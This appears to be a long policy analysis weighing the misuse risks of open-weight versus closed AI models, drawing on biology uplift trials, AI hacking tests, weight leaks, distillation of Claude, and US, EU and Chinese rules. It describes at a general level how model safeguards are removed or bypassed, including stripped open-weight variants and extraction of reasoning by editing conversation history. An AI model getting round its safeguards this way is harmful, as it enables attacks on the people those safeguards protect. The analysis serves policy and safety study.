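
*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial with 153 people, mostly undergraduates, who had little laboratory experience. One group used only the internet, and the other also used the best closed models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants worked without guidance on laboratory tasks that together modelled making a virus from its genetic sequence.

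In the trial, four of the 77 people with models (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). Because so few people succeeded, the true success rate with a model could plausibly be anywhere from a quarter to 2.6 times the rate without one.

Other results from the trial suggest a modest benefit. Participants with models got further on 21 of the 22 tracked steps, and a later analysis that combined the tasks estimated that a model made success about 1.4 times as likely, though the plausible range, from 0.74 to 2.62, includes no benefit. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

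Studies of work done on a computer found much larger effects. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found that novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with the internet alone. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes a study in which non-experts wrote instructions for an experiment to recover a virus. Their odds of producing a workable plan were 4.7 times as high with a model. This is a ratio of odds, not of success rates, so if 20% of the internet group had succeeded, about 54% of the model group would have, or 2.7 times as many.

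One possible explanation for the contrast between these studies is that a model can tell a beginner what to do, but the beginner still needs steady hands, suitable equipment and practice. AISI does report that novices in its unpublished studies succeeded at hard laboratory tasks with a model's help, and that those who used it more did better. But the heavier users may have done better because they were keener, and in the trial by Hong and colleagues heavier use did not predict success.

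Test scores should be a better guide to what attackers can do in hacking than in biology, because hacking requires no laboratory work. An AI agent can both explain an attack and run it, which further reduces the need for human skill.

These uplift studies did not compare open models with closed ones, but they are still relevant to openness. Hong and colleagues used models with the companies' safety classifiers switched off, which is roughly equivalent to an open-weight model with its safeguards removed. If open models lag by four to eight months, they should have matched the closed models of mid-2025 by early 2026. People can probably get at least as much laboratory help from open models as the participants did, although nobody measured that lag on biology tasks.

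### From test scores to harm

In the formula for harm, a controlled test measures something close to the success rate. It doesn't measure how many people use a model, how many of them are hostile or how many targets are undefended. Even the success rate is measured under artificial conditions. The network that Kimi K3 broke into had no staff defending it and no penalty for setting off alarms, and its designers had planted a route through it. The result shows that Kimi K3 can attack a small, poorly defended network once someone has given it a way in. Many real victims have networks like that, including those whose weak passwords and old flaws attackers used AI to exploit in 2026, but the result doesn't show that Kimi K3 could break into a well-run bank.

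Tests can also underestimate a model's abilities. AISI spent two weeks improving the software around one leading model, and the model's score on a set of hacking tasks rose by nearly ten percentage points. People who download an open-weight model can keep making such improvements for years after the developer's tests, so an estimate made at release may become too low even though the weights haven't changed.

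The state of defences can change a test's result even when the model stays the same. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman, Barry et al., 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 could compromise six recent versions of the Firefox browser, for about $1,000 of computing, between Mozilla publishing a fix and users receiving it. If Mozilla shortened that interval, the same model could be used against fewer people.

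Capability tests also don't show whether attackers or defenders gain more. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend its systems when OpenAI's agents broke in in July 2026. Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, argues that systems that stop one attack can prevent millions more. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI calls this overstated, because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital can't adapt that fast. The evidence on patching from WannaCry and the iPhone exploits supports his point for slow-moving organisations, but less so for companies that update software automatically.

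To compare what criminals can do with open and closed models, a test has to run the open model without safeguards and the closed model with them. Most capability tests switch off the closed model's safeguards, so they measure its lead but not how much of that lead a criminal could use. Someone Claude refuses to help would do better with Kimi K3, which is less capable but whose safeguards did not stop it attempting attacks in the government test. The closed model is the better choice for people who can get past its refusals, at least until the provider notices. Whether a model is open or closed should therefore matter most for novices, whom a well-protected closed model can block, and less for skilled teams like AISI's, which found a way past the safeguards of every system it tested.

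## How far the comparison carries over to model weights

Exploits, spyware and testing tools have a much longer record than AI models, but that record is useful for decisions about weights only where the tools and weights behave alike. They are alike in that nobody can recall copies of either. They differ in most other respects, and the differences don't all support the same policy.

### Point by point

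| Feature | Exploits and testing tools | Model weights | Where the difference points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of value | Exploits fade as owners install patches | The model keeps its ability | Caution |
| Range of uses | Breaking in, or testing for it | Almost any work with text or code | Restrictions cost more |
| Cost of use | Usually small | High for the strongest models | Openness, for now |
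| Value to defenders | Shows whether one attack works | Can find and fix new flaws | Openness |
| Safeguards | Licence checks at most | Refusals, which anyone with the weights can remove | Caution |
| Number of makers | Many | Few | Restrictions could work better |

Microsoft's patch made EternalBlue useless on each computer whose owner installed it, but nobody can do the same to published weights. A model that can find software flaws today will still be able to find them in five years, including flaws in programs that nobody has written yet. That is a serious reason to treat publishing weights as riskier than publishing an exploit, but it is stronger for some uses than for others. Programmers can patch each flaw that a model finds, and an old model will find fewer as defenders check their software with newer ones. Models don't become less useful for voice cloning or fake sexual images in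 this way, because one that was good enough in 2024 still is.

Restricting a model is disruptive because it has so many uses. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed an export licence before any foreigner could use its two strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The department cited a possible way round the models' safeguards against hacking, according to Lawfare, a site on law and national security. Anthropic could not check each user's nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone, as Khawam (2026) explains in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*. Customers lost every use of the models because of a concern about hacking. The court order against cracked Cobalt Strike servers had no comparable side effect.

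The use of general models is also harder to trace. Litvak could find public code inside malware because copied code leaves a pattern, but people can ask a model for something different every time. De Gregorio (2025, *Mitigating Cyber Risk in the Age of Open-Weight LLMs*) adds that anyone with the weights can turn off watermarks, the hidden marks that identify a model's output. De Gregorio would restrict particular abilities, such as reliably writing exploits for critical flaws, and leave the rest of the model open. This approach suits a general tool better than an all-or-nothing rule, if developers can learn to remove one skill and keep the others.

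Hardware limits who can run a strong model privately, though less than the price of the chips suggests. Stored at one byte per parameter, a model of 750 billion parameters, the size of the one underlying Z.AI's GLM-5.4, fills 750 gigabytes. An Nvidia B300 chip holds 288 gigabytes, so the model needs at least three of them. A model of 3 trillion parameters, the planned size of Z.AI's next flagship, needs at least eleven. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) links to an index that put the rent for one B300 at $7.19 an hour in late November:

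3 × $7.19 ≈ $22 an hour, and 11 × $7.19 ≈ $79 an hour

A teenager with a laptop could not run either model, but a ransomware gang could easily afford to. The cost of running a capable model is also falling, since Z.AI says that GLM-5.4 matches models three or four times its size.

Attackers who rent hardware also have to deal with a cloud company. The International Center for Law & Economics, a US research group, argues that policy should pay more attention to how people reach AI, including through cloud services, and to identity checks and monitoring. Hardware costs push some users of open weights towards channels that a provider can close. They don't affect people who use smaller models that run on a personal computer, which are enough to make fake images.

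Defenders gain more from a model than from an exploit. A published exploit lets a company test itself against one attack, whereas a model can look for flaws that nobody has reported. Mosk found this benefit among the companies with early access to Mythos, but most organisations did not have that access. A small software firm without it would have needed an open model to do similar work, such as GLM-5.2, which Hugging Face used for its own defence. The gain goes to organisations with staff who can act on what a model finds, and the hospitals that WannaCry shut down did not have such staff.

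Publishing a model's weights also lets people remove its safeguards. *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel) reports that Hugging Face hosts thousands of versions of open models whose safeguards have been deliberately removed, including hundreds made from OpenAI's gpt-oss. Exploits never had safeguards, so the history of hacking tools can't show how much this loss matters. Grok's image filters show that it matters only if the provider of a closed model builds safeguards in the first place.

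The last difference is that a few programmers can write a free attack framework, so new ones such as AdaptixC2 keep appearing, whereas only a handful of companies can train a leading model. If those companies agreed to hold something back, attackers would struggle to replace it, but the companies don't all answer to one government. The day after the Commerce Department's order to Anthropic, Z.AI released GLM-5.2 under a licence that lets anyone use it. Z.AI must have trained the model long before the order, so the release was not a response to it. GLM-5.2 was some months behind the best closed models, but customers who had lost access could download it as a substitute.

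### Whether closed models stay closed

Closing a model protects people only while its maker keeps control of the weights. RAND's 2024 study *Securing AI Model Weights* lists 38 ways to steal weights and describes five levels of security. The lowest should stop amateurs, and the highest should stop the priority operations of the most capable states, though RAND thought reaching that level would take years of further investment. The draft EU code of practice that De Gregorio examined referred developers to the third level, which is meant to stop criminal gangs and insiders.

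The known leaks and thefts of weights involved weaker models. LLaMA and Stable Diffusion leaked while their makers were still limiting access. In October 2022 an intruder broke into the code repositories of NovelAI, a writing and image service, and its image model was soon circulating online. In January 2024 an employee of one of Mistral's early customers leaked a compressed copy of an older Mistral model, the company's chief executive confirmed. All but NovelAI's model got out through people or places the maker had trusted with a copy or a preview, much as cracked copies of Cobalt Strike were made from legitimate ones.

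A hosted model is harder to steal than an exploit because its users receive only its answers, whereas a target can capture an exploit used against it, as Buckeye probably did with the NSA's tools. The size of the weights also helps a little, because terabytes leaving a data centre are easier to notice than an exploit that fits in an email. But 3 terabytes would take less than seven hours to copy over a one-gigabit line. A state that stole weights would also have good reason to keep quiet, so the absence of a known theft of a leading model is weak evidence that none has happened. The CIA acknowledged the same problem with its own hacking tools.

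Competitors can also copy part of a stronger model's ability without stealing its weights, by training their own model on its answers. This is called distillation, and companies routinely use it to make cheaper versions of their own models. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) accuses three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of distilling Claude without permission. Anthropic counted over 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. That is an average of fewer than 700 per account, which may be how the accounts passed for ordinary customers.

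*Anthropic Says Seven China-Based AI Labs Ran Industrial-Scale Claude Distillation Attacks* (ClawBeat, 2026) reports that by September Anthropic was accusing seven Chinese labs of distilling Claude and attributed 151 million exchanges to one Alibaba operation, more than nine times the February total. The labs allegedly used stolen credit cards and API keys, and bought transcripts of other people's conversations from resellers, so the trade in resold access serves AI developers as well as criminals. On 8 September, the US National Security Agency and other agencies also accused six Chinese companies of distillation.

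These figures measure how hard the labs tried, not how much their models improved. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) makes the same distinction about China's AI industry as a whole. In February, Interconnects, a newsletter about AI research, had treated the amount of improvement as the core question. China's commerce ministry credits the companies' progress to "long-term commitment to basic research and sustained investment in innovation", in a statement carried by Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. sanctions on Chinese AI companies* (2026). Neither side is neutral, and Anthropic competes with the labs it accuses.

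Events since October offer a rough test of whether distillation was essential to Chinese models. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) estimates that new methods cut the data that distillers could harvest by 90 to 99%. Zhou's *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action* (2026) describes some of these methods, such as stopping users from editing a conversation's history to draw out Claude's reasoning, and charging for malicious requests that return nothing useful. If distillation had been essential, Chinese releases should have slowed.

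Z.AI missed its planned November release of GLM-5.5, a 3-trillion-parameter model, partly because of the new defences, according to an unnamed person quoted by The Business Times. But it did release GLM-5.4 that month, and on 19 November a US rule began to restrict Chinese companies' use of advanced chips in foreign data centres. If open models fall further behind during 2027, it will be hard to tell whether the defences or the chip rule was responsible.

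Anthropic also argues that distilled models are unlikely to keep the original's safeguards. That is plausible, but MiniMax, one of the companies it accused, came close to Claude in Tech Against Terrorism's test of refusals. A distilled model can have safeguards if its developer adds them. The greater problem is that most of the accused labs publish their weights, so users can remove the safeguards. Distillation can therefore transfer some of a closed model's ability to an open one without a leak or any change in how the closed model is released.

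Staff are the remaining risk, as Williams showed at Trenchant. In January 2026 a jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of stealing AI trade secrets while working secretly with two companies in China. The secrets concerned AI infrastructure, not model weights. The Associated Press story *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms* (2026) reports that the judge later threw out the economic espionage counts and sentenced Ding to 12 months in prison, and that the Justice Department is appealing. Williams got 87 months for selling exploits. The cases differ in many ways, but a year in prison is a small deterrent to somebody who could sell a leading model.

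### What the EU, the United States and China require

Under the EU AI Act, a developer who publishes a general-purpose model under a free licence, along with its weights and a description of its architecture and use, can skip some of the paperwork that closed developers must supply. This exemption does not apply if the model poses "systemic risk", which the law presumes once training takes more than 10^25 operations. Above that threshold, developers of open and closed models have the same duties to test them, reduce risks and protect against theft. De Gregorio notes that the Act covers any model made available in the EU, so it applies to a Chinese company that posts weights on Hugging Face.

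Some of those duties make little sense after publication. A developer can't monitor copies that it doesn't run, and protecting weights from theft is pointless once anyone can download them. Under the voluntary code that accompanies the Act, open developers should therefore concentrate on documentation, warnings to users and safeguards added before release, according to Özcan and colleagues.

US policy on American open weights has changed little since July 2024, when the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the Commerce Department, concluded that the evidence did not justify restricting them. It recommended that the government keep collecting evidence and be ready to act. Control over closed models has become much tighter. Besides the June order to Anthropic, the administration began dictating in July which companies could use the newest models, according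 to CNBC's *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), though a White House official denied that the administration approves releases.

In August the White House gave companies a voluntary framework for testing models before release. It asks developers to submit closed American models with the most advanced hacking abilities, but not American open-weight models, as Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026) report in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*. An open model could still face review if its abilities jumped, according to Xinhua's *White House AI review excludes US open-weight models* (2026). By mid-October the government had not published the framework, and it was unclear which models the framework covered, as Conner (2026) notes in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI*.

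Exempting open models makes sense only while they are clearly weaker than closed ones. An article in Tech Policy Press calls a ban on open models "a terrible idea" but argues that their developers should have to reduce foreseeable risks, as other developers do. The hacking tests of Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 support that view, because government reviewers would want to examine any closed model that could break into a network on its own.

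Chinese open models face a different set of American rules. In October the government ordered its civilian agencies to stop using AI products from Chinese companies. Zhou describes a Senate defence bill that would extend a similar ban at the Defense Department to models substantially derived from Chinese ones. These measures protect the agencies from Chinese software, but they don't keep the weights from criminals, who favoured DeepSeek for ARTEX.

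China's draft export rules, published on 16 October 2026, would restrict 23 AI technologies. The technology behind a large model is covered if the model was trained with at least 10^26 operations, has at least 2 trillion parameters, or ranks among the world's ten most capable. *China's "AI ban" shakes the world* (Rong, 2026) finds that Kimi K3 and Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max exceed the size limit and that DeepSeek V4-Pro, with 1.6 trillion parameters, is covered because of its ranking. None of the three would face a real restriction, because the draft exempts technology that is already public through open-source release or academic papers. Baidu's closed model ERNIE 5.0 also exceeds the size limit but gets no exemption.

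Future open releases would need a licence, but the ministry promises to issue it automatically, almost as soon as a developer applies, according to Xinhua's *Commerce ministry explains the revised technology export catalogue* (Xie and Huang, 2026). The rules don't cover access through a website, an app or a programming interface, but installing a restricted closed model on a foreign customer's machines would count as an export. The draft would therefore make it harder to give a model to one foreign customer than to release it openly. It would also let the ministry see each important open release in advance, and the ministry could later make the licence less automatic.

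That would be closer to keeping the most capable future models in China, an option Chinese officials discussed earlier in 2026, according to Gradient Flow's *What We Actually Know About China's AI Export Controls*. The draft also bans the export of technology for using AI to generate malicious code and restricts technology for using AI to find software flaws. It's unclear how those items would apply to a general model that can do both.

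### Four positions on releasing weights

The history of hacking tools contains something for and against each of the main positions.

| Position | Finding that supports it | Finding that counts against it |
|---|---|---|
| Release freely and judge by marginal risk | About two thirds of the flaws attackers used had no public exploit code | Flaws with public code drew nearly 15 times as much attack activity |
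| Tie release to tests | Leaked CIA documents led to few attacks, and leaked working exploits to many | Vetting of buyers did not keep Cobalt Strike from criminals |
| Delay release while defences adapt | Attacks tended to come earlier when exploit code appeared before the patch | WannaCry spread two months after Microsoft's patch |
| Restrict the most capable weights | WannaCry's makers reached a few organisations without EternalBlue and over 200,000 computers with it | Coruna reached criminals with no known public release |

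The NTIA's report is the best-known official statement of the first position. It compares open models with closed models and other existing technology, and supports restricting weights only if the difference justifies it. In a 2026 letter described by Lawfare, Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and more than 230 other companies and organisations made a similar case against broad restrictions. Some have a commercial interest. Zhou points out, for example, that Nvidia profits when more people run models on their own chips.

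Developers of open models also argue that open release keeps control of AI from concentrating in a few companies, as Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, wrote in 2024. The best evidence for this is Anthropic's shutdown of two models in June 2026, when it cut off customers worldwide because of one letter from one government. Nobody could have cut off people running their own copies. An article in Just Security argues that most governments and universities can't afford to build leading models and will adapt open ones, so they would turn to Chinese models if the US retreated from open release.

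Open developers also believe that public scrutiny finds problems that a company's own tests miss. Outsiders can examine an open model without its maker's permission, and Tech Against Terrorism could measure the effect of removing safeguards only because somebody had been able to remove them. But scrutiny of software helps because developers can patch the problems it finds, whereas people who find a dangerous ability in published weights can't remove it from the existing copies.

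Özcan and colleagues hold the second position. Most models would stay open under their proposal. A model that crossed agreed danger thresholds but was valuable to science would either go only to verified researchers, as some medical databases do, or be studied by outsiders in a controlled environment without giving them the weights. Some models might never qualify for any kind of open release. Government AI institutes would set the thresholds, because each developer now decides alone. Within weeks of OpenAI's release of gpt-oss, DeepSeek and Alibaba released models of similar ability without presenting tests comparable to OpenAI's.

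The weak point is giving access to verified researchers, since vetting did not stop copies of LLaMA or Cobalt Strike from leaking. Controlled environments avoid this because no copy leaves the developer, but they are a form of closed access and lose the independence that open developers value. Test results also go out of date quickly, as OpenAI's hacking results for gpt-oss did within a year.

Closed developers already often delay general release. Anthropic's Project Glasswing and OpenAI's Daybreak gave selected partners first access to the companies' strongest hacking models, and Z.AI did something similar before publishing GLM-5.3. Mosk's results suggest that a head start helps the companies that get it. How long it should last depends on how quickly the slowest important defenders can patch. Open models trail closed ones in hacking by four to seven months, which is ample for the quickly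 patched products in Kenna's data but at most a quarter of the 900 days that organisations needed for the slowest. Delay also achieves little against fake voices and images, because nobody is preparing a patch for them.

The case for restricting the strongest weights is that publication cannot be undone. Someone who publishes an exploit can hope that a patch will limit the harm, but there is no equivalent fix for published weights. Elizabeth Seger and colleagues at the Centre for the Governance of AI argued in 2023 that some future models could be dangerous enough that their developers should not publish them, at least at first. Restriction is more likely to work for weights than for exploits because so few companies can train a leading model.

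Others want limits for economic reasons. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser now at OpenAI, calls open weights "inherently decelerationist" because they discourage investment in leading models. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) replies that Ball can't claim both that the best models are far more valuable and that free ones will destroy the reason to build them. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has described Chinese open models as a threat to American intellectual property and said that sanctions were "on the table". These arguments are about who profits from AI, so evidence about misuse can't settle them.

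The main practical objection to restricting open weights is that one country can't do it alone. In 2026 the strongest open models came from China, whose draft rules make publishing weights easier than most other ways of exporting them. An American limit on American weights would have left GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 available. It could make a difference only if Chinese developers held back too, or if American open models overtook the Chinese ones. Otherwise people could use the Chinese models instead, just as hackers could use Metasploit if Sliver were taken offline.
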